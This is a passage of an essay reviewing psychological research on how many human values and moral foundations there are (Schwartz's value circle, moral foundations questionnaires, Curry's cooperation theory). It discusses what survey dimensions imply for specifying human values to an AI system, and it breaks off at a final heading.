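### Does the circle hold everywhere?

Steinmetz and colleagues combined 318 tables of correlations among the ten values, covering about 251,000 people in 65 countries. The tables differed a lot, so the researchers grouped those with similar patterns into eight clusters and tested the circle in each.

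In a true circle, the correlation between two values depends on the angle between them. A simple version of the rule is:

correlation = a + b × cos(angle), where a + b = 1

For illustration, if a and b are both 0.5, two values 36 degrees apart have a correlation of about 0.90, and two values on opposite sides of the circle have a correlation of zero. Steinmetz and colleagues used a more flexible version that let the distances between neighbouring values vary, because Schwartz had specified only their order.

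Three clusters, with 151 of the 318 tables, fitted the circle well, while two others, with 79 tables, clearly did not. In both of these, openness to change and self-enhancement were on one side, and conservation and self-transcendence were on the other. The usual two axes had more or less merged into one, which the researchers thought might run from modern to traditional outlooks. One of the two clusters came mostly from Eastern European countries in the European Social Survey, but the other was culturally mixed. Some Eastern European samples were also in clusters that fitted the circle much better.

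The remaining three clusters gave mixed results. In one, all ten values were positively correlated, even those on opposite sides of the circle. Steinmetz and colleagues suspected that respondents in that cluster tended to rate everything alike, which would reflect how people fill in questionnaires more than what they value. They also warned that the tables within most clusters still differed substantially. Even so, their results make it hard to treat two axes as a fixed feature of human values, since a single axis describes some populations better.

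### Newer tests of the nineteen values

Larger studies have since used a revised questionnaire with 57 items. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, tested 32 language versions of it on 53,472 people. It measured fifteen of the nineteen values reliably in the vast majority of the 49 cultural groups, meaning that answers to the questions about each value were consistent with one another. It measured two more reliably in most of the groups.

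China is a useful test because earlier results there conflicted. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a reanalysis of six Chinese samples from the meta-analysis by Steinmetz and colleagues. Five of the six fitted the theory poorly. A later survey of 10,652 Chinese students supported the circle. Wang and colleagues gave the newer questionnaire to 9,590 people aged 11 to 60 and found that the circle broadly held, though some values were out of place. Reliability, which has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.81 for protecting nature to 0.47 for humility, with being dependable at 0.55 and face at 0.54. The four larger groups of values scored between 0.83 and 0.90, partly because each combines many more questions.

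The study's factor analysis tested the values within each of the four groups separately, so it couldn't show whether humility differs from the wish not to upset others, which was in another group. Those were the two values that were not separate on one of the 2012 maps, so the study does not resolve one of the main doubts about whether there are nineteen distinct values.

The European Social Survey has also adopted the nineteen values. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) presents a new set of 20 questions for the survey, with two for achievement and one for each of the other values. Researchers can use the answers to score people on either ten values or nineteen, but they can't use them to test whether the nineteen are distinct, because that would take a factor analysis with several questions about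 each value.

Before the new questions were used, interviewers tested them on 21 people in Germany, including refugees from Ukraine. Some of the Ukrainians asked whether they should answer as the person they were before the war or the person they were now, so the team added the word "now" to the instructions. A score on this scale therefore reflects what someone cares about when they answer, and they may not expect that to last.

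### Starting from a longer list

All of these studies began with Schwartz's theory and used questions written or chosen to fit it, which limits what they can find. A questionnaire with three questions on each of nineteen values won't reveal a twentieth that nobody asked about. *Testing and Extending Schwartz Refined Value Theory Using a Best–Worst Scaling Approach* reports three studies, with 784, 439 and 383 people, that used forced choices between values instead of separate ratings. The results supported the existing nineteen values and the addition of a twentieth, animal welfare.

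Some researchers have tried to avoid this limit by collecting as many items as they can before grouping them. In *A Hierarchical Taxonomy of Human Goals*, Chulef, Read and Walsh (2001) assembled 135 goals and asked three groups of adults of different ages to judge which were similar. In *Toward a Comprehensive Taxonomy of Human Motives*, Talevich, Read and colleagues (2017) used the same approach with 161 motives from about a century of psychological writing.

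Both teams used hierarchical cluster analysis. This method joins the items that people judge most alike, then joins the resulting groups until everything belongs to a single group. The result is a tree, and the number of categories depends on where one cuts it. Talevich and colleagues found three broad categories near the top of their tree and called them meaning, communion and agency. These divided into nine narrower categories, including family, health, and morality and virtue, which divided further.

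These trees measure something different from Schwartz's circle. The trees group goals that people judge to be similar, while factor analysis groups goals that tend to matter to the same people. People may judge being a good parent and having a happy marriage to be very similar goals, even if those who care most about one are not those who care most about the other. So there is no reason to expect the two methods to find the same number of values, even if they start with the same list.

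Economists have a further reason to keep a list long. Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Szembrot (2014), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, compiled 136 aspects of well-being because they wanted to build an index of how well people's lives are going. They had about 4,600 Americans choose between options that offered more of some aspects and less of others, and used the choices to estimate how much weight people give each aspect. Family, health, security and freedom were among the aspects with high weights. To build such an index, economists need to know how much health someone would give up for more freedom, and they can't learn that from a score for a broader category containing either one.

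The right number of values therefore depends on the purpose. Schwartz and colleagues say that researchers may divide the circle in their theory into nineteen, ten, four or even two parts to suit their question. A researcher who wants to predict an attitude can merge values that predict it equally well. Merging is much harder to justify when deciding between outcomes, because it must not matter which of the merged values people get.

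| Number | What the researchers count | How they arrive at it | What it is useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Growth and self-protection | Dividing Schwartz's circle in half | Studying very broad motives |
| 4 | Openness to change, self-enhancement, conservation, self-transcendence | Merging neighbouring values | Comparing people's general outlooks |
| 7 | Four of the original values and three merged pairs | Factor analysis of 21 questions | Scoring a short questionnaire |
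| 10 | Schwartz's values of 1992 | Theory, checked against maps of survey answers | Comparing results with older studies |
| 15 | More specific values | Factor analysis of 40 questions | Getting clearer results from older data |
| 19 | Schwartz's refined values | Theory, maps and factor analysis, with 57 new questions | Explaining particular attitudes |
| 135 or 161 | Goals or motives, before grouping | Collecting items, then judging which are similar | Cataloguing what people pursue |
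| 136 | Aspects of well-being | Collecting items, then asking people to choose between them | Weighing one good against another |

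## How many moral foundations are there?

Schwartz's values include anything that might guide a person's life, from pleasure to the protection of nature. Moral foundations theory covers only the judgements people make about right and wrong. Someone can think a world with no music or adventure would be much worse without thinking anybody in it had behaved badly. Even a settled list of moral foundations would therefore leave out much of what people value.

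The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed moral foundations theory in 2004 to explain how people everywhere can have a morality and still disagree fiercely about what is moral, even within one group. They argued that evolution prepared humans to acquire a few moral concerns, and that each culture builds its own rules on them.

The theory's original list has five foundations. Care is compassion for others who are suffering. Fairness covers cheating, unequal treatment and failure to return favours. Loyalty means standing by one's group and condemning those who betray it, and authority means respecting ranks and the duties that go with them. According to the theory, purity began as a way to avoid disease and now also covers chastity, sacred things and acts that seem degrading even if they hurt nobody.

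Atari, Haidt and colleagues, in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), give an example of how a foundation supports a local rule. Brahmins in India thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death, because they believed death brings a kind of pollution. The theory traces this rule to purity. But nobody could work out the rule from the word "purity" alone, so a list of five foundations classifies moral rules without specifying them.

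Haidt and his colleagues later set five criteria for a foundation. People must often raise the concern when they judge others' behaviour, and violations must trigger automatic emotional reactions. The concern must be widespread across cultures, though not necessarily universal. There must be evidence that people are born prepared to acquire it, and biologists must already have a good evolutionary explanation for it. The theory's founders never claimed that exactly five concerns meet these criteria. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (Musa, Müller and Hopp, 2026) mentions liberty, honour and ownership as candidates that other researchers have explored.

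### Testing the first questionnaire

The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 scored questions, six for each foundation. Half ask how relevant a consideration, such as whether someone was cruel, is to deciding whether an act is wrong. The other half ask how much respondents agree with a statement, such as one about being proud of their country's history.

Haidt's group tested it on 34,476 people, mostly from Western countries, who answered online. Five factors fitted the answers better than any other number they tried, but the comparative fit index was only 0.824, well short of the 0.90 that Schwartz and colleagues treated as a minimum. Zakharin and Bates (2021) list many later results in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, including indices of 0.829 in a national sample from New Zealand, 0.749 in one from Finland, and about 0.68 among students in South Korea and Sweden. In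 New Zealand and Sweden, the five-factor model still did better than its rivals. Five foundations may therefore describe the answers better than two do, but still miss much of the pattern in them.

The most demanding test used a 20-question version with 8,055 people in 27 countries. According to *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, the five-factor model failed to converge, meaning the program could not find an acceptable solution. In each of the first nine countries, it estimated a correlation above 1 between at least two foundations, which is impossible and usually indicates that a model has more factors than the data can support. The researchers then let some questions count towards different foundations. The new model ran in six of the next nine countries, but in only two of the last nine. They acknowledged that the questionnaire's short length and fixed question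 order may have contributed to the failure.

Moreira, de Souza and Guerra found only two factors in Brazil, using samples of 341 and 371 adults. The two factors matched the theory's own division between the "individualising" foundations (care and fairness), which protect individuals, and the "binding" foundations (loyalty, authority and purity), which hold groups together.

Harper and Rhodes (2021), in *Reanalysing the factor structure of the moral foundations questionnaire*, added nine questions about liberty to the questionnaire and surveyed 428 people in Britain. A standard test indicated five factors, but two of these had very few questions, so the researchers settled on three: traditionalism, compassion and liberty. In a second sample of 322 people, the three-factor model had a comparative fit index of 0.87, compared with 0.73 for the five foundations and 0.66 for those five plus liberty.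 However, the comparison was uneven because the researchers raised the three-factor model's index from 0.77 by removing the questions that fitted it worst, and did not do the same for the other models.

The wording of the questions matters too. Harper and Rhodes describe an experiment in which liberals scored high on loyalty when the questions were about a labour union instead of a country. The original questionnaire may therefore have measured patriotism as much as loyalty in general.

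Some researchers also dispute the claim that the foundations are innate. Zakharin and Bates cite research that found no sign that people inherit their scores, and found that the scores change over time. The foundations could still be innate even if the scores are not heritable, because heritability measures how much of the difference between people is genetic. A trait that everyone is born with, such as having two legs, can show almost no heritability. The lack of heritability does count against the idea that people are born with more of one foundation than another.

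### Did the question format hide the foundations?

Some of the poor results may come from mixing two kinds of question. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* tested the theory in 30 societies and concluded that the five factors hold in both Western and non-Western cultures. Zakharin and Bates report that this study used only the 15 relevance questions. The comparative fit index was 0.94 for both the 4,971 people in Western countries and the 1,997 elsewhere. However, the links between questions and their foundations differed in strength between the two groups, so equal scores may not mean equal concern.

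Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Morality*, kept both kinds of question and changed the model. Suppose one respondent calls almost every consideration "extremely relevant" but is slow to agree with general statements. That person's relevance answers will resemble each other whatever foundation they concern. A bifactor model allows for this by splitting each answer into three parts:

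answer = effect of the foundation + effect of the question format + error

In five samples totaling 464,229 people, this model fitted much better than the standard one. It also changed how strongly the foundations correlated with people's attitudes, so some earlier findings about morality and politics may partly reflect the format of the questions.

Zakharin and Bates found that format was only part of the problem. They surveyed 2,271 people in Britain, kept the 2,039 who passed their attention checks, and divided them randomly into two halves. They used one half to build a better model step by step, then checked each step on the other. The comparative fit index rose as follows:

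| Model | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Five foundations and two question formats | 0.843 | 0.828 |
| Adding individualising and binding factors | 0.901 | 0.883 |
| Adding two more foundations | 0.918 | 0.901 |
| Adding a left-right "tilt" | 0.950 | 0.936 |
| Adding a general factor | 0.963 | 0.956 |

The two extra foundations came from splitting loyalty into loyalty to clan and to country, and separating purity from sanctity. Purity concerned disgusting or unnatural acts. Sanctity had only three questions, about God's approval, chastity and the different roles of men and women. Care and fairness did not change.

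The tilt raises a person's answers about care and fairness while lowering those about authority and purity, or the reverse. It captures how several moral concerns shift together between the political left and right. The general factor raises all the answers together. People who score high on it may take morality more seriously, or may just tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire.

This model also fitted four other data sets, with 9,225 people in all, including samples from the United States, Australia and China, so it is unlikely that Zakharin and Bates had merely fitted quirks of their British sample. But their model has 232 adjustable numbers, compared with 100 for the plain five-factor model, which makes a good fit easier to achieve. On a second index, which penalises complexity more heavily, it scored 0.941 in the full British sample, just under the 0.95 standard they had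 set. As the table shows, the two extra foundations also accounted for a small part of the improvement. The evidence for a tilt and for the broad individualising and binding factors is therefore stronger than the evidence for exactly seven foundations.

### From five foundations to six

Critics had meanwhile objected that "fairness" covers two different ideas. Suppose two bakers earn £100 together and one does three-quarters of the work. Equality would give each baker £50, while proportionality would give £75 to the one who did more and £25 to the other. A person can want pay to follow effort and also want the government to reduce inequality, so the two ideas are not opposite ends of one scale.

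Atari and colleagues therefore split fairness into equality and proportionality and kept the other four foundations. They wrote a second questionnaire, the MFQ-2, with 36 new questions in a single format, six for each foundation. They developed it with 3,360 people in five populations, tested its structure on 3,902 people in 19 populations, and compared it with the old questionnaire in another 1,410 people. The six-factor model had a comparative fit index of 0.979, far higher than the original questionnaire had ever achieved with five factors.

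Researchers in Türkiye then tested the MFQ-2 on 1,099 people, a sample that matched the population by age and gender. A lenient version of the six-factor model, which let each question relate to several foundations, scored 0.990 for fit. A stricter version that tied each question to one foundation fitted noticeably worse. Five questions, including three about authority, were more closely related to another foundation than to their own. The foundations were so strongly related to each other that the researchers could combine all six into one overall moral score.

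Wild, Fobi and Möhring, in *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (2025), analysed answers from 1,049 trainee teachers in Ghana. Six factors fitted best, with a fit index of 0.980, but two factors reached 0.958 and a single factor 0.956. All three pass the usual threshold of 0.95, so passing it does not show how many foundations there are. The individualising and binding groups correlated at 0.97, which leaves little reason to separate them in Ghana. The purity questions had a reliability of only 0.58. Wild and colleagues suggest that Ghanaian respondents may interpret some of the questions differently from people in the West.

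*Proportionality as a predictor of utilitarian sacrifices* (Cantarero, Wnęk and colleagues, 2026) found an acceptable fit for six factors in Poland, across three studies with 765 people. People who cared more about proportionality were also more likely to think that doctors can save more lives than workers can. None of the other five foundations was associated with that belief, including equality, the other half of fairness. *The Spanish moral foundations questionnaire-2* (Magallares, Frisari and Catena-Fernández, 2026) tested the six-factor structure on 956 people in Spain and concluded that the questionnaire works well there.

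Six may not be the final number. Wild and colleagues report that when Zakharin and Bates tested the MFQ-2 in Britain and the United States, loyalty again split into loyalty to one's country and loyalty to one's group. Musa and colleagues have published a plan to compare the six-factor and seven-factor models using responses from about 1,200 people in Germany.

### One concern or seven kinds of cooperation?

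All these studies start from the foundations and test how well people's answers fit them. Two rival theories instead derive the number from a view of what morality is, and each arrives at a different one.

Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and other psychologists reduce morality to a single concern, harm. According to their theory, called dyadic morality, an act seems wrong to the extent that people perceive someone harming a victim. But people also condemn acts that seem to hurt nobody, such as burning a flag in private. Defenders of the theory can answer that these people do perceive a victim, perhaps the nation or the soul of the person who commits the act. If so, cultures share a concern about harm but disagree about who can be harmed, and how.

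Neither version of the questionnaire tests this answer, because neither includes a question about whether respondents see a victim. The overall moral score in Türkiye fits a theory in which morality has a single concern, but it doesn't show that the concern is harm. In that sample, answers about authority separated high scorers from low scorers better than answers about care did.

Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues propose seven kinds of morality instead. Behavioral Scientist's *What's Wrong with Moral Foundations Theory* explains how they derive the number from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on what others do. Some of these situations are contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In others, everyone can gain by cooperating, and theorists distinguish several types of these. Curry's theory, called morality as cooperation,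 holds that humans evolved or invented a solution to each type, and that these solutions make up morality:

- Helping relatives, who share one's genes, leads to family duties.
- Coordinating with others for mutual advantage leads to loyalty to one's group.
- Exchanging favours over time leads to reciprocity, gratitude and forgiveness.
- Settling conflicts by displays of strength or generosity leads to heroism.
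- Settling conflicts by giving way leads to deference.
- Dividing a disputed resource leads to fairness.
- Recognising who had something first leads to respect for property.

The article mainly criticizes moral foundations theory for having no such principle behind it. The theory's founders have called their original list "arbitrary" and said that it drew on only five books and articles. As a result, the article argues, the list has no separate foundations for family, reciprocity, heroism or property. It also argues that care is too general, since people look after relatives, friends and strangers for different reasons, and that purity should not be on the list, because avoiding disease is no more a problem of cooperation than avoiding predators.

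The objection to purity as a moral foundation depends on accepting that morality is cooperation. The Brahmins who condemned a son for cutting his hair were making a moral judgement, whether or not the rule helped anyone to cooperate. Curry must either find a hidden cooperative purpose for such rules or say that they are not moral rules. Game theory also does not fix the number of foundations at seven, because Curry and colleagues claim only that there are at least seven well-established types of cooperation.

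Surveys have not shown which of the two lists is better. The researchers in Türkiye also used Curry's questionnaire, and its seven factors fitted slightly better than the six foundations, at 0.997. They then had participants choose how much money to put into a common pool that benefited everyone. Overall scores on Curry's questionnaire correlated at 0.22 with the amount people gave, compared with 0.06 for the MFQ-2. But across eight outcomes, including religiosity and political views, the MFQ-2 explained an average of 12% of the variation, compared with 5% for Curry's questionnaire. Curry's questionnaire could be expected to predict cooperation better because its list is built around cooperation, and the MFQ-2 to predict religiosity better because it includes purity and authority.

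### Building many values from seven

Curry and colleagues have also proposed that the seven kinds of cooperation are elements that combine into more complex "moral molecules", so that their short list of moral values can generate a long one.

The simplest molecules join two elements, and seven elements make 21 possible pairs. The next step is to find a moral idea that matches each pair. Respect for one's parents, for example, joins family with deference. Friendship can be seen as joining loyalty with reciprocity, since friends take each other's side and return favours.

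Larger molecules join three or more elements, and 99 of these are possible. With the 21 pairs and the seven single elements, this makes 127 combinations, or 2⁷ − 1. An eighth element would raise the total to 255. A theory with a few elements can therefore allow for many distinct values, and someone who counts seven moral values may be describing the same system as someone who counts 127.

The proposal is hard to test, because an imaginative person could probably find a moral idea to match almost any combination of elements. It would be more convincing if people who didn't know the theory broke familiar values down into the same elements, or if the theory correctly predicted which combinations no society treats as a value.

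Like Frankena's satisfaction and excellence, the combinations leave most of a value's content unspecified. Family and property together suggest rules about inheritance, but the same combination fits both societies that have left the farm to the eldest son and societies that have left it to the youngest.

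## What does a dimension found in survey data tell us about what people value?

A short list of dimensions would contradict the complexity thesis only if it fully specified what people want. Psychologists' methods can't show that it does. Factor analysis and multidimensional scaling both start from differences between people's answers, so they can't detect a value that everyone holds to the same degree.

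### Twelve goods and two dimensions

Suppose everyone in an invented population values exactly twelve goods. They all give ten of these, including health, friendship and freedom, a weight of 5 on a six-point scale. The weights for the other two, adventure and prestige, vary from person to person. They range from 1 to 5, average 3 and are independent of each other. A researcher asks three questions about each good, 36 in all.

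To see how two questions x and y vary together, the researcher takes the average over all respondents of

(x − mean of x) × (y − mean of y)

This average is the covariance, and a correlation is a rescaled covariance. Huismans and Van Schuur point out that Schwartz's analyses depend on the same deviations from the sample mean. For health, every deviation is 5 − 5 = 0, so its covariance with everything else is zero and its correlations are undefined. The same is true of all thirty questions about the ten shared goods. The other six questions form two groups of three, and the researcher correctly reports two dimensions. Real respondents would occasionally make mistakes, but random mistakes don't vary together, so they would not add a third dimension.

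Suppose an agent has only those two dimensions as its goal, and each person scores a future by multiplying the amount of each good by its weight and adding up the results. One future contains 10 units each of adventure and prestige and nothing else. Another contains 9 units of each and 10 units of each of the ten other goods. The agent, using the average weights, scores these futures at 60 and 54 and chooses the first. An average person, who also values the ten goods the agent ignores, would score them at 60 and 554. Even someone who gave adventure and prestige the maximum weight would score them at 100 and 590, so everyone in the population would prefer the second future.

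No real survey is this extreme, but the values that people share most widely tend to vary less. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, give figures for 54,673 adults in 29 European countries, on a scale from 1 ("very much like me") to 6 ("not like me at all"). Benevolence had the most favourable average, 2.01, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.81. Stimulation averaged 3.35, with a standard deviation of 1.20. Part of this difference in spread may arise because answers near the end of a scale have less room to vary. Correlations adjust for each question's spread, so a value that varies little can still show up in them. But random error makes up a larger share of the variation in its answers, which weakens their correlations with everything else.

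People also agree on a good deal across cultures. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, found a ranking of values that most cultures share, and 83% of their samples correlated with it at 0.80 or higher. That ranking comes from the samples' averages, which are subtracted as the first step of a factor analysis.

### What centring removes

Researchers who use Schwartz's questionnaires usually subtract each person's average rating from each of that person's ratings, a step called centring. Schwartz recommends it because he thinks trade-offs between values influence behaviour.

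In six samples, Borg and Bardi found that nearly all the values rose and fell together on the largest dimension, which accounted for between 27% and 46% of the variation in the ten value scores. People's positions on this dimension were almost identical to their average ratings, with correlations of 0.978 or higher, so centring removes nearly all of it.

Many researchers regard that dimension as merely a habit of agreeing with any statement on a questionnaire. Borg and Bardi suspect that it also reflects how much values guide a person's life. People with higher average ratings were more likely to report a sense of direction in life (a correlation of 0.22) and to feel positive about themselves (0.24). These correlations are small, and the habit of agreeing could also produce them.

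Centred scores cannot serve as the weights in a utility function. If someone rates health 6, friendship 5 and power 4, subtracting their average of 5 gives centred scores of 1, 0 and −1. An agent that used these as weights would ignore friendship and try to reduce the person's power.

Centring would not reveal how much people value the ten shared goods in the invented population either. Someone who rates adventure and prestige at 5 has an average of 5 and a centred score of 0 for health. Someone who rates them both at 1 has an average of 4.33 and a centred score of 0.67 for health. Health now seems to matter more to the second person, although both people rated it at 5. The ten goods would appear on the researcher's map opposite adventure and prestige, but only because their centred scores fall as the ratings of those two rise.

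### Differences between people and the mind of one person

A dimension can separate people well without describing how any one of them thinks. *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* (Borsboom et al., 2009) illustrates this with coffee. Drinking coffee might make every individual more neurotic, even if the people who drink the most are the least neurotic. The same could be true of values. People who prize tradition may care less than others about independence, yet a threat to their country might make each of them care more about both.

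The chapter describes simulations in which the psychologist Peter Molenaar and his colleagues gave each simulated person a different structure. Some people's answers varied over time along one factor, and others' along as many as four. When the researchers compared the simulated people with each other, a single factor fitted the data well. Molenaar and two colleagues later showed that, conversely, people who all have the same single factor can differ from each other in arbitrarily complex ways. Borsboom concludes that a factor structure found by comparing people is, by itself, no evidence about the structure within a person.

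Borsboom, Mellenbergh and Van Heerden had made a related point in 2003 by imagining Einstein taking an intelligence test. He looks at the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. General intelligence may explain why he scores higher than other people, but it is not one of the steps that led him to 13. Similarly, a benevolence score may help explain why Ann visits a sick neighbour more often than Bob, but it does not describe what Ann cares about when she goes.

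In exceptional cases, such as mood or arousal, a person may vary from day to day along the same dimension on which people differ from each other. To find out whether this is true of a value, researchers would have to question the same people many times. Averaging each person's answers is not enough, because *Observed correlations between person-means depend on within-person correlations* (2024) shows with simulations that correlations between these averages reflect both how people differ from each other and how each person varies over time.

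A method called unfolding uses each person's whole set of priorities to put people and values on the same map, with each person close to the values they rate highly. When Borg and Bardi used uncentred ratings, they needed a third dimension for people's average ratings, but the values themselves formed an almost flat circle in each of five samples. In *Age and Personal Values*, Borg, Hertel and Hermann found that the circle was largely the same at different ages, both across and within individuals. These findings are good evidence that many people's priorities fit the circle when they answer the questions, but they don't show that the circle also describes how one person's priorities shift from month to month.

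### Which questions, and how much they leave out

The dimensions also depend on what the researcher asks. Schwartz and colleagues explain that, among the original ten values, those presumed to be broader got more questions, so universalism got more than hedonism. The more questions there are on a subject, the larger its share of the total variation. If a researcher added thirty questions about gardening, which some people love and others ignore, the largest dimension in the results could be how much people value gardening.

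Even when the questions are fixed, the researcher can choose different axes. Strack and Dobewall (2012), in *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries*, turned Schwartz's usual axes by 45 degrees. If s is a person's position on self-transcendence and o is their position on openness to change, the new axes are:

growth = 0.707 × (s + o)

social focus = 0.707 × (s − o)

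Openness and self-transcendence locate a person on the map just as well as growth and social focus do. The data therefore can't show which pair represents people's two basic concerns, and an agent meant to serve "the two human values" would have no basis in the data for choosing between the pairs.

Strack and Dobewall then measured how much of the variation in 21 questions each new axis explained, in 98 samples from 33 European countries. Growth explained between 2% (Turkey in 2008) and 22% (Austria in 2002), and social focus between 10% and 29%. Together they left at least 49% of the variation unexplained in every sample. A tendency to rate everything alike accounted for another 12% to 32%. In nine samples, from Hungary, Romania, Slovakia, Turkey and Ukraine, growth explained less than 5%. Each question contributes 4.8% of the total, so in those samples the axis summarised hardly more than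 one question.

Some of the unexplained variation is random error, but some comes from the subject of a particular question. For example, a person may care about nature much more than their position on either axis would suggest. Someone deciding whether to drain a marsh has to take that into account, although a researcher predicting how people vote can often ignore it.

### A label is not a definition

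Suppose psychologists agreed on Schwartz's nineteen values and recorded how much a person cares about each on an eight-level scale. Eight levels take three bits, since 2³ = 8, so the whole profile takes 19 × 3 = 57 bits, or about seven bytes. This can distinguish 144 quadrillion profiles, far more than there are people, yet the profile seems to be the kind of short specification that the complexity thesis rules out.

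But the profile contains only weights, and someone has to supply the meanings of the names it depends on. Schwartz's definition of benevolence, for example, is sixteen words long and refers to the welfare of people with whom one is in frequent contact. The definition takes up about 800 bits as plain text, and a machine would still need more information about what welfare is.

Suppose a man asks his sister for money, and she knows that he gambles. Lending it would please him, but refusing might protect him. Which choice is benevolent depends on how bad his gambling is, what he needs the money for, and whether he would be better off making his own mistakes. If she gave benevolence the highest possible weight, the answer would be important to her, but she would still have to work out what it was.

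Philosophers make a stronger version of this point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts "thin" concepts, such as right and bad, with "thick" ones, such as kind, courageous, selfish and cruel. Thick concepts seem to describe an act and judge it at the same time.

In 1979, the philosopher John McDowell argued that nobody can codify what virtue requires. However carefully someone wrote rules for kindness, following them mechanically would seem wrong in some cases. He later added what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* calls the disentangling argument, an argument against the idea that "cruel" combines a neutral description with an attitude of disapproval. If it did, an outsider who didn't grasp the disapproval could learn the description and correctly predict which new acts people would call cruel.

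McDowell doubted that this is always possible. Mocking a man's stammer, leaving a dog in a hot car and giving a patient false hope can all be cruel, and they may have nothing else in common that a neutral description could pick out. Philosophers call this shapelessness. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that anyone who thinks thick concepts can't be reduced to simpler parts must accept shapelessness. They must then also accept a radical holism, on which a feature that makes one act better may make another worse, and particularism, which denies that moral judgement depends on general principles. Critics may find this too much to accept.

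Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith object that children learn a word like "cruel" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases, mostly in agreement with each other. If cruel acts had no pattern in common, it would be hard to explain how a finite brain does this. Simon Blackburn accepts that there may be no neutral pattern but denies that this refutes the view that moral judgements express attitudes. The things people find funny may have no neutral pattern either, and it would not be surprising if they had only a human reaction in common. Blomberg adds that it is far from obvious why philosophers who think moral judgements express attitudes need to split thick concepts into two parts.

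The complexity thesis could be true whether or not thick concepts are shapeless. If they are, no neutral rule of any length captures what counts as cruel, which is a stronger claim than the thesis makes. If Jackson and his colleagues are right, there is a pattern that a brain can store, but a brain can store a great deal, so the pattern may still be complex. Only a short neutral definition would be evidence against the thesis, and their argument doesn't provide one.

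### One dimension and a long code, a hundred dimensions and a short one

A survey can find few dimensions in values that need a long specification, or many in values that need only a short one. For example, if the members of a religious community accept every line of the 900-page code they live by, and differ only in how much they would sacrifice to keep it, a survey of them would find one dimension, strictness. But an AI serving one of these members would need the code as well as the strictness score. At 2,000 characters a page, the code contains over 14 million bits before compression.

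In a hypothetical game, the whole world consists of a hundred switches. Each player gives every switch a whole-number weight from 0 to 7 for being on, and the weights are unrelated to each other. A large enough survey, with several questions about each switch, would find a hundred dimensions. Yet given a player's weights, which take up 300 bits, one line of code can specify what that player wants by adding up the weights of the switches that are on.

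Both examples fit the same rough sum:

length of a person's values ≈ length of what everyone shares + length of what is particular to that person

The number of dimensions found in survey data is a clue only to how complex the differences between people's values are. The complexity thesis is about the total complexity of a person's values, and nearly all of that could lie in what everyone shares.

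### The case for the taxonomies

The dimensions predict what people think and do. In Borg and Bardi's European data, people who valued tradition attended religious services more often, with a correlation of 0.27. Going around Schwartz's circle of values from tradition, the correlation falls through conformity (0.16), security (0.12), power (0.05) and achievement (0.02) to hedonism (−0.14), then rises through stimulation (−0.07) and self-direction (−0.06) to universalism (0.04) and benevolence (0.03). This is almost as smooth a pattern as his theory predicts. The predictions are weak, since even tradition accounts for only about 7% of the variation in attendance, but they come from a few very general questions.

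The circle also recurs in many cultures, though not all. A recurring structure doesn't guarantee that people interpret the questions the same way. *Operationalising Moral Foundations Theory* cites a comparison in which Iranians and Americans understood the first Moral Foundations Questionnaire so differently that their average scores could not be compared. It also reports that the newer questionnaire avoids this problem for every foundation except purity.

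Taxonomists can go further and argue that the dimensions reflect how human motivation works. People everywhere have limited time and money, and it is hard to seek novelty and preserve old customs at the same time. If such conflicts cause the pattern in people's answers, the circle is more than a convenient summary. A good fit to the survey data isn't enough to show this. Borsboom (2006) points out that principal components, a common way of summarising survey answers, are calculated from the answers and so can't cause them. A factor in the stricter sense could be a cause. If it is, answers to different questions should be unrelated among people with the same position on that factor. The best evidence would come from following people over time and checking whether, when one value becomes more important to them, its neighbours on the circle do too and its opposites become less important.

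Even if taxonomists established all of this, it would not conflict with the complexity thesis. The two would conflict only if taxonomists also claimed that any two outcomes with the same scores on their dimensions are equally good, and that a few lines of neutral language are enough to say how to score an outcome. Schwartz claims neither. He contends that virtually every value people list can be sorted under one of his headings. Yudkowsky's side, in turn, would have to deny that a few dimensions can summarise how people differ, and the complexity thesis gives them no reason to.

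One could test the claim about equal scores by looking for counterexamples. Suppose an old friend visits a woman in hospital every week. In another version, her family secretly pays an actor to play a devoted new friend. She never learns the truth, and she feels equally happy, safe and cared for in both versions. If someone scoring the two versions on only the nineteen values gave them the same marks, but most people firmly preferred the real friend, the nineteen values would have left something out. A taxonomist could add a twentieth value for sincerity and look for the next counterexample. If the additions never stopped, the list would come to resemble the one Yudkowsky's side expects. If they stopped after a handful, and every value on the list had a short neutral definition, the complexity thesis would be false.

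## Can values be specified briefly to a system that already knows about humans?

The religious community's 900-page code took over 14 million bits to write out. But if an AI already has a library of a million books that includes the code, a programmer only has to give it the code's shelf number. Twenty bits are enough to number a million books, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576.

Conditional complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces an object when other information is supplied free. If K stands for Kolmogorov complexity, then:

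K(values) ≤ K(model of humans) + K(values given the model) + a small constant

Describing human values from scratch could take a very long specification, but a short one could be enough for an AI that already has a good model of humans. Nobody has measured either length. But large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing, have made this a practical possibility.

With a short pointer, the programmer would no longer have to supply all the data. That would remove much of the practical worry behind the complexity thesis, though it wouldn't refute the thesis.

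A short pointer to human values can still be hard to write. Suppose an AI's model represents separately what people say they want, what they do, what they approve of when they see it, and what they would want after long reflection. Two bits are enough to select one of the four. But the programmer has to decide which one is right and then find it in the model, which is hard because a trained neural network has no index of what it represents.

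### Predicting values and wanting them

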